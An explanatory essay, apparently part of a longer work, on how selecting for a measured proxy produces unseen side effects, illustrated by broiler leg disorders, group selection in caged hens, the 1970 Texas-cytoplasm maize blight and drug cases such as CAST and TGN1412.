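Suppose the chickens in a flock weigh 2 kg on average at five weeks. A breeder weighs them all and keeps the heaviest as parents, and these average 2.4 kg. Their chicks will not average 2.4 kg, because some of the chosen birds were heavy for reasons they can't pass on, such as a good place at the feeder. The breeder's equation predicts how much of the parents' advantage will reappear in the chicks:

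R = h²S.

S, the selection differential, is the parents' advantage over the flock average, here 0.4 kg. R, the response, is the chicks' advantage. The heritability, h², is the proportion of the variation in the flock that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. For growth in chickens it is about 0.4, so

R = 0.4 × 0.4 kg = 0.16 kg,

and the chicks should average 2.16 kg.

A bird's deviation from the average weight is A + E, where A is the part it can pass on and E is everything else. If A accounts for 40% of the variance and is unrelated to E, the best estimate of A is 40% of the deviation. Parents that are 0.4 kg heavier than average therefore have an average A of 0.16 kg. A chick receives, on average, half of its father's A and half of its mother's, so the chicks' expected weight is also 0.16 kg above the average.

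The selection differential is larger when the breeder keeps a smaller share of the birds. It equals iσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the trait and i, the selection intensity, is the parents' advantage in standard deviations. If weights have a standard deviation of 0.25 kg, keeping the heaviest 14% of birds gives an intensity of 1.6 and a differential of 0.4 kg. Chickens suit this method well because a breeder can reject most of each generation and still maintain the size of the flock. According to the University of Alberta, a hen can have about 120 chicks a year and a cock nearly 1,000, whereas a cow may have one calf.

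Breeders estimate heritability by checking how closely relatives resemble each other. They can also select for a few generations and divide the response by the selection differential, which gives the realized heritability. Neither method identifies the genes involved. The estimate goes out of date because selection changes the frequencies of the genes it acts on. In several long experiments on mice, selection eventually stopped having any effect. A breeder who measures every generation will notice such a change and can adjust, so the equation only has to be roughly right for one generation at a time.

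### Traits that nobody selected

Many genes affect several traits at once, and genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to pass to the offspring together. Selecting for one trait therefore usually changes others. Breeders call such a change a correlated response. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula for the change in trait 2 when the breeder selects only for trait 1:

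CR₂ = i h₁ h₂ r_g σ₂.

Here h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the unselected trait. The genetic correlation, r_g, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the inherited parts of the two traits vary together.

Take deformed leg bones as the second trait. Suppose that 10% of the flock have them, that their heritability is 0.05, and that their genetic correlation with weight is 0.3. A yes-or-no trait with a frequency of 10% has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. The breeder who gained 0.16 kg also gets

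1.6 × √0.4 × √0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.02.

In one generation the proportion of birds with deformed legs rises from 10% to about 12%, although the breeder never examined the birds' legs. (The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no traits.) These inputs are realistic. In *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines*, Kapell, Hill and colleagues found genetic correlations of 0.09 to 0.37 between weight and various leg disorders in broilers, which are chickens raised for meat. For turkeys, *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* reports an estimate that each unit of genetic gain in weight comes with a loss of 0.27 units of walking ability.

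The correlation a farmer can see in the pen may be misleading. The visible correlation, r_p, combines the genetic one with an environmental one, r_e:

r_p = h₁h₂r_g + √(1 − h₁²) √(1 − h₂²) r_e.

A lame bird may eat less because walking to the feeder hurts, so suppose the environmental correlation between weight and bad legs is −0.1. With the other numbers unchanged, the genetic term is 0.04 and the environmental term is −0.08, so the visible correlation is about −0.03. Heavy birds in this flock have slightly better legs than light ones, yet selecting for weight makes the next generation's legs worse. To discover this, the breeder has to check whether heavier families have more lameness.

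Breeders therefore have a model, and it can be large. A programme that tracks forty traits needs forty heritabilities and 780 genetic correlations. These numbers summarize what happens when birds with certain records reproduce, but not why. Rauw and colleagues write that without knowledge of the underlying physiology, selection is "essentially a black box technique". They also warn that estimates of genetic correlations are seldom precise, and that a correlation measured in one population may not hold in another. The model omits any trait that nobody records.

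### What selection for growth produced

In a study published in 2014, a University of Alberta team tested whether better feed and housing could explain the growth of modern chickens. They raised three strains together for eight weeks on the same modern diet, with 180 chicks of each strain. Research stations had kept two of the strains without selection, one since 1957 and the other since 1978. The third was the Ross 308, a commercial broiler, as sold in 2005.

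| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Feed per kg of weight gained, to 42 days | Feed per kg of breast meat, from 22 to 56 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.88 kg | 28.2 kg |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 1.90 kg | 17.0 kg |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.67 kg | 9.4 kg |

Weight at six weeks had risen by a compound 3.3% a year over 48 years. The diet followed recommendations for the modern bird, which may have disadvantaged the older strains, and the 1957 birds spilled some of their feed. Neither problem comes close to explaining a more than fourfold difference in weight. Researchers who had earlier fed old and new strains the diets of both periods attributed 85 to 90% of the increase to genetics.

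This was a great success by the measure the breeders had chosen. Rauw and colleagues collected over a hundred references on what else had changed. In one comparison, 9.7% of commercial broilers from 1991 died within 42 days, compared with 2.2% of birds from a 1957 strain. Tibial dyschondroplasia, a plug of abnormal cartilage in the shin bone, affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the older strain. The two strains came from different populations, so selection for growth may not explain all of the difference.

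Broilers also developed heart problems. Ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, used to occur in chickens kept at high altitude, where oxygen is scarce. From about 1980 it appeared in broilers at sea level as well. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* explains that more muscle needs more oxygen, so the heart has to pump more blood through the lungs. If the blood vessels there are too narrow for the extra flow, pressure rises and overloads the right side of the heart. Fast growth does not make heart failure inevitable, according to the same review.

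The effects on fertility were just as clear in some birds. Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens during mating, and the industry switched entirely to artificial insemination. In an experiment with one line of chickens bred for high weight and another for low weight, 17.1% of the heavy line's eggs were defective, compared with 2.4% of the light line's.

Experiments on such lines also revealed a change in appetite. When researchers damaged part of the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control eating, light-line hens became obese but heavy-line hens did not. Selection had probably already disabled the mechanism that makes a hen stop eating. Force-feeding gave a similar result. On their first day, light-line chicks could take in 150% more food than they ate by choice, while heavy-line chicks could take in no more. The breeders wanted heavy birds and did not intend to change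 their appetite, but birds that don't feel full gain weight, and weighing a bird could not show why it was heavy.

Rauw and colleagues favour a general explanation called resource allocation theory. An animal has limited energy and nutrients for growth, movement, reproduction and fighting disease. If selection directs more of them to growth, less remains for the rest, and the theory predicts that traits outside the breeding goal will suffer first. This would explain the weaker immune responses that Rauw and colleagues report in fast-growing birds. It explains the loss of appetite control less well, because a bird that eats more has more energy and nutrients to allocate.

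Rauw and colleagues were looking for harmful effects, and they concede that beneficial ones probably exist as well. Their evidence on dairy cows is mixed. In one experiment with only twenty cows, those selected for milk took 217 days after calving to conceive again, against 74 for unselected cows. In another, with more than a thousand cows, the difference was 110 days against 99. The evidence of harm is stronger for broilers. They suggest this is because broiler breeders had selected harder, over more generations, and for little except weight.

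### Putting legs on the scoresheet

Breeders responded by measuring more. Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding*, describe how breeding goals widened over four decades from production alone to include health, welfare and reproduction. Their company, Aviagen, now records more than forty measures on every bird in its core flocks. It combines each bird's records with those of its relatives to estimate the bird's breeding value for each trait, the inherited part called A above. A selection index then weights these values and adds them into one score.

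Suppose the breeder in the earlier example breeds only from birds without deformed legs. The parents then have a deformity rate of 0% instead of 10%, a differential of 10 percentage points. With a heritability of 0.05, this lowers the next generation's rate by only half a point, while selection for weight raises it by two, so legs still get worse. Relatives matter because the legs of hundreds of them are a much better guide to a bird's genes than its own legs are.

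If breeders knew every bird's breeding values exactly, they could select for weight while holding leg health constant and still get a fraction √(1 − r_g²) of the growth that selecting for weight alone would give, where r_g is the genetic correlation between the two traits. At a correlation of 0.3, they would lose only about 5% of the gain. They would lose 56% at 0.9 and all of it at 1. Real breeding values are estimates, so the actual loss is larger, but a moderate side effect still leaves plenty of room to improve both traits once breeders measure it.

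Kapell and colleagues report on three Aviagen lines that contribute to the Ross 308. From the mid-1980s the company discarded every bird with crooked toes or deformed leg bones, and later also those whose X-rays showed abnormal cartilage. The frequency of deformed leg bones fell by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points a year over 25 years, and that of abnormal cartilage by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Crooked toes became rare in two lines. The breeders made this progress without having to find the genes responsible, even though the genetic correlations between these defects and weight were still unfavourable.

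The company put a lot of work into measurement. Scorers trained for at least two years before they could judge birds for breeding, and one stayed on the team from 1965 to 2012. When a more accurate X-ray device arrived in 2007, the recorded frequency of abnormal cartilage went up, so the old device had been missing cases. Hock burn, a skin sore on the leg, had become so rare that there was little left to select against, so in 2010 the company began giving the birds less fresh litter to make more of them develop it. The slightly worse conditions showed which birds were prone to the sore, much as adding blue squares shows which rule a network has learned.

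Five of the six people who wrote this study worked for Aviagen, and they did not correct the trends for changes in feed, lighting and litter, so some of the improvement may have come from better care. Deformed leg bones still affected 8.6 to 12.9% of birds in the most recent generations. *Managing health issues in broilers* (2026) also reports that selection has reduced leg problems, but that fast-growing broilers still show signs of impaired walking. The cause is hard to isolate because, as *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* points out, breeders changed body proportions and breast size along with growth rate, and all of these affect the load on the legs.

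Delay makes faults harder to correct. Breeders do most of their selecting in small core flocks, and the results take about four years of multiplying and crossing to reach farms. If a fault appears only under farm conditions, breeders may have selected the core flocks in the same direction for another four years by the time anyone sees it.

So far the repair has been successful but incomplete. The breeders needed to know which traits to watch, how to measure them and roughly how they related to growth. They did not need a physiological account of lameness, though one might have let them predict the problem instead of discovering it in millions of birds. Rauw and colleagues argue for studying the biology for this reason.

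### Choosing cages instead of hens

A different problem arises when an animal does well at the expense of its neighbours. Egg producers often kept hens in cages of nine to twelve, where the birds pecked one another, sometimes to death. Producers usually dealt with this by trimming the birds' beaks. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs could make the pecking worse.

Suppose a calm hen lays 200 eggs a year in a cage of nine. An aggressive hen gets more food and lays 10 extra eggs, but her pecking makes each of her eight cage-mates lay 5 fewer.

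| Aggressive hens in the cage | Eggs from each aggressive hen | Eggs from each calm hen | Average for the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 210 | 195 | 196.7 |
| 5 | 190 | 175 | 183.3 |
| 9 | 170 | – | 170 |

In any mixed cage, an aggressive hen lays 15 more eggs than a calm one. A breeder who always keeps the best layers will therefore keep the aggressive ones, and the flock's average will fall from 200 to 170. The breeder's equation seems to fail here because it leaves out the effect a hen's genes have on other hens. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* uses the term associative effects for these, and direct effects for what an animal's genes do to its own performance. In a cage of n hens, a hen's total contribution is

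direct effect + (n − 1) × associative effect.

For the aggressive hen this is 10 − 8 × 5, or 30 eggs fewer than a calm hen contributes.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that selected on the total instead. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, Muir housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Because the hens in a cage were related, those from a family prone to pecking pecked their own relatives, and their cage scored badly. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* explains that the cages held nine birds and that the aim was to improve both survival and egg number.

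In the second generation, 68% of the hens died within a year. By the sixth, only 8.8% did, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone, with no neighbours to peck them. Most of this improvement had happened by the third generation. The average number of eggs per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237. Much of this increase came from hens living longer, but the daily laying rate also rose, from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred hens. Muir concluded that group selection might have made beak-trimming unnecessary.

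One weakness of the design is that the unselected hens lived in single cages, so they do not show how deaths among unselected hens in group cages might have changed over the same years. A change in lighting, for example, could have reduced pecking in the group cages without affecting hens that lived alone. Muir later compared his hens with commercial hens, all with untrimmed beaks. In 1994 The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s* quoted him as saying that 40% of the commercial hens had died after about thirty weeks, against 4% of his own. The article mentions only twelve birds of each kind, and one death among twelve would be 8%, so the real numbers must have been different.

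An experiment on Japanese quail gives cleaner support because it compared two selection methods side by side. According to *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, researchers limited the birds' access to food and selected two lines for weight at six weeks. In one line they counted only each bird's effect on its own weight. Over 23 rounds of selection, weight in this line did not increase, and deaths rose by about 0.32 per hatch. In the other line they also counted each bird's effect on its companions, and weight rose by about 0.52 grams per hatch. The margins of error were nearly half of each estimate, but a later experiment on the same population confirmed the result.

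Muir fixed a serious fault without finding the genes for pecking or explaining why hens do it. Unlike the old score, his new one distinguished hens that laid well from hens that did so at their neighbours' expense. He did have to recognise that the harm came from other hens in the cage. If the deaths had come from an infection in the water supply, selecting whole cages would have had no special advantage.

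The new score was still a proxy for what people wanted. Muir took better survival as proof of better well-being, and hens are better off when they aren't pecked to death. But a hen could be miserable in a small cage and still survive and lay eggs, and then neither individual nor group selection would favour happier hens. A spokeswoman for the animal rights group PETA told the Monitor that it was absurd to breed calmer hens for cages when the industry should have been developing humane housing.

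### One cytoplasm in most of the crop

Chicken breeders could see leg problems and deaths increase, but the fault in the plants of 1960s maize breeders produced no symptoms in their own fields.

The fault came from a method of saving labour. A maize plant produces pollen in its tassel and seed on its ears. To make hybrid seed, a company plants two lines in neighbouring rows and has to stop the seed-bearing rows from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels by hand. Then breeders found plants in Texas that produced no working pollen because of something in their cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Cytoplasm contains the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have a few genes of their own, and a maize plant inherits it only from its mother. A company could therefore breed seed-bearing rows that never needed detasselling. A gene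 from the other parent restored fertility in the plants that farmers grew from the seed.

By 1970 about 85% of American hybrid maize carried Texas cytoplasm, so most of the crop shared a single set of mitochondrial genes. The crop still looked varied because farmers could choose among many hybrids with different nuclear genes.

Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had been present in the United States since at least 1923. The usual strain, race O, did limited damage and attacked maize equally whatever its cytoplasm. *T-Toxin Virulence Genes* describes how a far more aggressive new strain, race T, spread through the crop in 1970. Race T produces a poison called T-toxin. The genes for it lie in about a million letters of DNA that race O lacks, and this extra DNA accounts for all of race T's added virulence. *Odyssey of environmental and microbial interventions in maize crop improvement*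 notes that race T is particularly virulent on maize with Texas cytoplasm. Estimates usually put the country's loss that year at about 15% of its maize, worth around a billion dollars.

In 1961 researchers in the Philippines reported that maize with Texas cytoplasm suffered much more from the blight than maize with normal cytoplasm. Breeders in the United States saw no such difference in their own fields and regarded the problem as local to the Philippines.

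The breeders' trials were accurate about race O. The formula for correlated response would not have helped either, because it multiplies the genetic correlation by the variation in the second trait, and in American fields the sensitivity of Texas cytoplasm caused no visible variation in disease. More seasons of testing would have revealed nothing until race T arrived. The breeders had no equivalent of the chicken company's reduced litter, which exposed a weakness while there was still time to act on it, though the Philippine fields came closest.

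In the 1980s researchers traced the weakness to a single mitochondrial gene, T-urf13. According to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*, the gene arose when parts of two other genes joined. About 88% of its sequence comes from a stretch of DNA that normally codes for no protein. Its protein sits in the inner mitochondrial membrane. Plants with this protein are male-sterile and sensitive to both the fungal toxin and the insecticide methomyl. How the protein causes sterility remained unclear long after its discovery.

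This explains why breeders could not correct the fault the way they had corrected chickens' legs. Growth and leg deformity share only some of their genes, so a breeder can look for families that are good in both respects. Sterility and toxin sensitivity came from the same gene, a genetic correlation of 1, and as long as that gene stayed intact, no selection among plants with Texas cytoplasm could keep one trait and remove the other. Breeders had to give up the cytoplasm, so American seed companies went back to normal cytoplasm and to pulling off tassels. South African breeders withdrew Texas cytoplasm after an outbreak there in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management*. Both did this years before anyone identified the gene, because they only needed to know that the cytoplasm was responsible.

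A complete model of the maize plant would have revealed its sensitivity to T-toxin in advance, which successful harvests could not do. Even then, breeders would have needed to know that a fungus able to make the toxin existed or might evolve. They could have limited the damage with much less knowledge by planting maize with several kinds of cytoplasm. If 20% of the crop had carried the Texas type instead of 85%, and those plants had suffered as badly as they did, the national loss would have been between 3 and 4% instead of 15%. The loss would probably have been even lower, because the fungus would have spread more slowly between scattered fields.

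## Medicines used before anyone knew how they worked

For most of history, doctors also worked by results. They gave willow bark for fever because patients improved, without knowing how it worked. Under today's strict rules, a company must show in trials on people that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but it doesn't have to explain how the drug works. Two trials, one of heart drugs in the 1980s and one of an antibody in 2006, show why testing matters even when the reasoning behind a drug looks sound.

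### Aspirin and lithium

According to *Aspirin*, a review of the drug's history and action, a clergyman named Stone reported in 1763 that he had treated 50 feverish patients with willow extract. In 1897 the chemist Felix Hoffmann made a pure and stable relative of the active substance, and aspirin tablets went on sale in 1900. People had been taking the tablets for 71 years when John Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin reduces the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation.

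Learning how aspirin works was still useful. According to *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin*, researchers in the late 1960s measured how long people bled after taking aspirin and judged its effect on clotting to be weak. In the 1970s, others found that it disables an enzyme that blood platelets use to make thromboxane, which helps them clump together. This explains how aspirin prevents clots, which is now one of its main uses.

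Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is harder to use safely. The psychiatrist John Cade discovered its effect on mania in 1949, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1970. Its mechanism is still unclear. According to *Retrospective analysis of lithium treatment*, researchers suspect that it inhibits certain enzymes and alters how cells pass on signals. The toxic dose is only about twice the effective one. Sheikh, Qassem and colleagues (2022) warn in *Advances in Therapeutic Monitoring of Lithium in the Management of Bipolar Disorder* that levels above 1.2 millimoles per litre of blood plasma can be fatal. If the dose is too low, the illness can return.

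Doctors manage this with blood tests, which is feedback in place of a mechanism. *Lithium compromises the bioenergetic reserve of cardiomyoblasts mitochondria* links lithium's practical use to the arrival of methods for measuring it in blood. When a patient takes the drug regularly, the level settles where the kidneys remove lithium as fast as the patient takes it in:

average level = daily dose / clearance,

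where clearance is the volume of plasma that the kidneys clear of lithium each day. Suppose a patient's level is 0.8 and another medicine then cuts the clearance by 40%. On the same dose the level rises to 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, which is in the toxic range. A blood test reveals the rise, and the doctor can bring the level back to 0.8 by cutting the dose by 40%. The doctor needs to know that the level is proportional to the dose, but not what lithium does in the brain.

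The blood level makes a good signal because it responds within days. Mood would be a poor signal because episodes can last for weeks and a patient may go months without one. But the level is still a proxy for what doctors and patients care about. Like the feedback path in Black's amplifier, it sets the target for the correction, and blood tests can't show whether that target is right. To find the right level, researchers have to follow patients and count relapses, and they still disagree. *What is the optimal serum level for lithium in the maintenance treatment* reports recommended minimum levels from 0.4 to 0.8.

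### What regulators ask for

When reviewing a new drug application, the FDA considers whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the manufacturer can make the drug consistently (Congressional Research Service, *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*). It does not require the company to know how the drug works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives the example of metformin, a common diabetes drug whose mechanism is still not fully clear. According to the same review, a well-understood mechanism can let a company shorten or skip one stage of testing.

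Estimates of how many drugs lack an explanation depend on what counts as an explanation. *What do we know about the mechanism of action of drugs* (Araujo, Kwon and Seoane-Vazquez, 2013) covers the labels of 902 medicines that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2012. The labels gave a known mechanism for 67.6% of conventional drugs and 85.2% of biologics, which are antibodies and other medicines made by living cells. The share was 92.9% for drugs against infections and 19.8% for drugs acting on the nervous system. It was zero for anti-inflammatory and antirheumatic drugs, although Vane had explained the main action of aspirin-like drugs decades earlier, so labels seem to understate what scientists know.

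In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) counted the drugs with no known target, the molecule in the body that a drug acts on. Earlier reviews had put the share at 7%. The researchers found 127 drugs with no recorded target among 1,382 approved drugs in a database. They set aside 49 that were unsuitable for the search, such as diagnostic agents and drugs that don't act on proteins, which left 78. They used a computer program to compare these with chemicals known to bind to more than 2,500 targets, and suggested a target wherever the resemblance was too close to be chance. Most of the missing targets were already in the scientific literature. After another update of the database, only 13 drugs still had no recorded target, about 1% of the total.

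The same search found a drug whose accepted mechanism was wrong. Pharmacologists had believed that benzquinamide, a treatment for nausea, worked by blocking histamine and muscarinic receptors. When Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues tested it in the laboratory, it had almost no effect on either type, but it did bind to dopamine receptors, an accepted target for anti-nausea drugs. Benzquinamide had won approval despite this error because approval depended on its effects in patients.

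Knowing a drug's target also doesn't amount to having a complete model. *Exploring DrugCentral*, a more recent account of a drug database, lists 724 proteins through which 1,905 drugs produce their effects. But the list doesn't show what else a drug does or which patients it will harm. Araujo and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a drug's mechanism and its withdrawal for safety reasons. This is weak evidence that knowing the mechanism doesn't improve safety, because regulators withdraw so few drugs that a moderate benefit would be hard to detect.

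### How researchers find new drugs

Mechanisms might still matter for discovering drugs, even if they matter little for approving them. Since the 1980s, most companies have started by choosing a target and searching for a chemical that acts on it. The older approach is to try chemicals on cells, tissues or animals and keep those with a useful effect, even if nobody knows why they work. In 2011 Swinney and Anthony traced the origins of first-in-class drugs, those that work in a new way. Among small molecules, which are conventional drugs rather than biologics, they found that the older approach had produced more. In 2014 Eder and colleagues at the drug company Novartis found that the newer approach had produced more.

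| | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules found through a target | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules found by their effect | 28 | 32 |
| Biologics | 25 | 34 |
| Other | 5 | 2 |

Part of the difference comes from definitions. Eder and colleagues counted all but one of the biologics as discoveries through a target, which raised that total to 78. They also reserved the term "phenotypic screening" for testing large numbers of mostly random chemicals for an effect, and credited it with only eight drugs. Another 25 came from work on a chemical with known effects. One of these, varenicline, helps people stop smoking and derives from a plant substance known since 1912 to act like nicotine. Swinney and Anthony had classed varenicline under phenotypic screening, as their list in the course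 slides *Come vengono scoperti i nuovi farmaci?* shows.

The later count also covers five more years, in which many drugs found through targets reached the market. Eder and colleagues calculated a median of 22 years from the first relevant publication to approval, so a method that became common in the late 1980s would have had little time to produce approved drugs by 2008. Swinney and Anthony had considered such a delay but saw no strong sign of it in their data.

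The extra years cannot explain everything, however. At least seven of the 32 small molecules that Eder and colleagues traced to an effect won approval after 2008, which leaves at most 25 from the decade in which Swinney and Anthony had found 28. One reason for the difference is that Eder and colleagues counted only the first drug to act on each target, while Swinney and Anthony also included drugs that acted on an old target in a new way, such as the antipsychotic aripiprazole.

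A third count found an even smaller role for target-based discovery. *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023) reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and traced only 9.4% of all approved small molecules to tests on a target. Many approved drugs date from before such tests existed, so the low share is weak evidence of which method works better today.

Eder and colleagues make the better case that target-based discovery now produces more new drugs, and their figures also suggest that knowing the target saves time. Drugs found through a target took a median of 8 years from patent to approval, against 16 for the others. But a drug can succeed without a known mechanism. Of the 33 drugs they classed as found through their effects, nine still had an unclear or unknown mechanism when the paper was published.

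### The heart drugs that worked on the wrong measure

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors hoped to prevent deaths with drugs that suppressed the beats. The FDA approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from the early 1980s had already linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease.

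The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the design. From June 1987, 27 medical centres set out to recruit 4,400 patients. Each patient first tried the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed went on to the main trial. The trial then randomly assigned them to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded to a drug, by the measure doctors were using.

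In April 1989 the trial's safety board looked at the results so far. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The organisers stopped both drugs at once. The final figures, after an average of ten months, were these:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
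| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Of the 755 patients given the drugs, 432 took encainide and 323 took flecainide. Their death rate was 8.3%, compared with 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called the difference in total deaths highly significant.

Before the trial, two explanations fitted what doctors had seen. The extra beats might trigger fatal rhythms, in which case suppressing them would save lives. Or damaged heart muscle might cause both the beats and the deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would not prevent the deaths. Watching more untreated patients could not have shown which was right, because both explanations predicted more deaths among patients with frequent extra beats. The trial's result fitted neither explanation by itself, because the drugs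 themselves caused harm.

The CAST results are consistent with extra beats being harmful. Suppose that suppressing them halved deaths from irregular heartbeats, from 2.2% to 1.1%. The observed rate on the drugs was 5.7%, so their other effects would have added 4.6 percentage points. The trial measured the sum of all the drugs' effects, including those nobody had thought of, whereas the count of extra beats reflected only one of them. Developers who judge a language model by the score used to train it can miss the training's other effects in the same way.

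Closer observation of individual patients would probably not have revealed the danger. The drug and placebo groups had similar numbers of non-fatal problems, including fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks, so no rise in milder events gave a warning. A doctor could not have learned much from experience either. Among twenty such patients over ten months, the expected number of deaths was 0.7 without the drugs and 1.7 with them, and a doctor who saw two deaths could easily blame the original heart attacks.

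The trial continued with moricizine under the name CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the organisers changed the entry rules to enrol patients at greater risk of serious rhythm problems. This time they also compared the first two weeks of treatment with placebo or no treatment. In those weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 in the comparison group. The organisers ended the trial early, in 1991. Longer-term treatment had shown no sign of a benefit, with 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from irregular heartbeats on moricizine and 42 on placebo.

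Doctors still argue over how far the CAST result applies. Guidelines extended the warning from patients like those in the trial to people with many other forms of heart disease, and to related drugs that the trial had not included. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* both criticise this as going beyond the evidence. CAST enrolled people with recent heart attacks at a time when few received treatment to reopen or bypass blocked arteries, and the later review appeared almost four decades after the trial began. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the drugs are safe for other patients. When the trial ended, nobody knew how the drugs had caused the extra deaths, so doctors had no good way to tell which patients were out of danger. Reliable knowledge of the mechanism would be most useful here,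 because it could help predict the drugs' effects in people no trial has covered.

### TGN1412

The antibody TGN1412 had a clear rationale. T cells, which direct much of the immune system, normally need two signals to become active, one from a receptor that recognises a specific invader and one through a surface protein called CD28. According to *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm*, TGN1412 acted on CD28 and could activate T cells without the first signal. In laboratory animals, this mainly increased the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system. TeGenero, the company developing the drug, hoped to use it against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases.

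On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of the antibody TGN1412, at a unit inside Northwick Park Hospital in London. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who later treated the men in intensive care, describes what happened. Six men received 0.1 milligrams of the antibody per kilogram of body weight, and two received salt water. Within 90 minutes, all six who received the antibody had a violent inflammatory reaction, as their immune cells released large amounts of signalling molecules called cytokines. Most developed severe headaches, and all had muscle pain, falling blood pressure and fever. Eight hours after the infusion, their median count of lymphocytes, the white blood cells that include T cells, had dropped by 97%. The lungs and kidneys of all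 six began to fail. All six men survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and some suffered permanent injury.

The antibody activated T cells through CD28, as expected, but the balance of cells that responded in people was unexpectedly different from that in animals. In humans the antibody also strongly activated effector memory T cells, which can release large amounts of cytokines. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, the equivalent cells in the monkeys used for safety testing lack CD28, so the antibody could not have activated them. Nobody knew about this difference in 2006. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that it took six years to work out the science.

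The first attempts to reproduce the reaction failed, even though researchers had the antibody and knew the outcome. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that scientists at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control added TGN1412 to human blood and saw no cytokine release. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* describes how the reaction appeared when researchers fixed the antibody to a surface before exposing human white blood cells to it. Another review, *Living in LALA land?*, adds that researchers had probably underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which binds to different receptors.

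A complete model of the human immune system would have prevented the disaster, but none was available, and TeGenero's partial model was falsely reassuring. A better test on human cells would have shown the danger, even if no one could explain it. The review *TGN1412* lists a low-level release of cytokines in monkeys among the findings that should have made the company more cautious.

### What trials in stages can and cannot show

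The drugs in CAST did well on a proxy and TGN1412 had a plausible mechanism, but in both cases only a trial in people revealed the harm. Drug developers therefore test in stages. After laboratory and animal studies, a phase 1 trial gives small doses to a few volunteers, mainly to check safety. Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit in a larger group of patients and helps set the dose. Phase 3 usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

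Small doses limit the damage if harm grows gradually with the dose and appears before the next person is exposed. The TGN1412 trial met neither condition. TeGenero based its starting dose on what animals tolerated, but that dose was far too high for people. The men began their infusions ten minutes apart, and the earliest symptoms took about 50 minutes to appear, so at least five of the eight had begun their infusions before anyone could have noticed a problem. If the staff had waited a day after giving the first man the antibody, they could have spared the other five who received it. In December 2006, an official inquiry under Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations on trial design.

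Randomization protects against a different mistake. If doctors choose who gets a drug, they may give it to sicker or healthier patients, which would affect the difference in outcomes. Random assignment balances the groups on average in every respect, including features nobody has thought to measure. Luck can still make the groups differ, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference it is likely to produce. In CAST the death rates differed by 4.8 percentage points, and the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to luck alone, was about 1.2 points. Luck would produce a gap four times the standard error in fewer than one in 10,000 trials. This conclusion doesn't depend on any theory of how the drugs affect the heart.

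The power to stop a treatment also matters. When CAST's board acted, fewer than 40% of the planned 4,400 patients had entered the main trial. The board could see the results for each group, which the treating doctors could not, and could end the treatment before more patients died.

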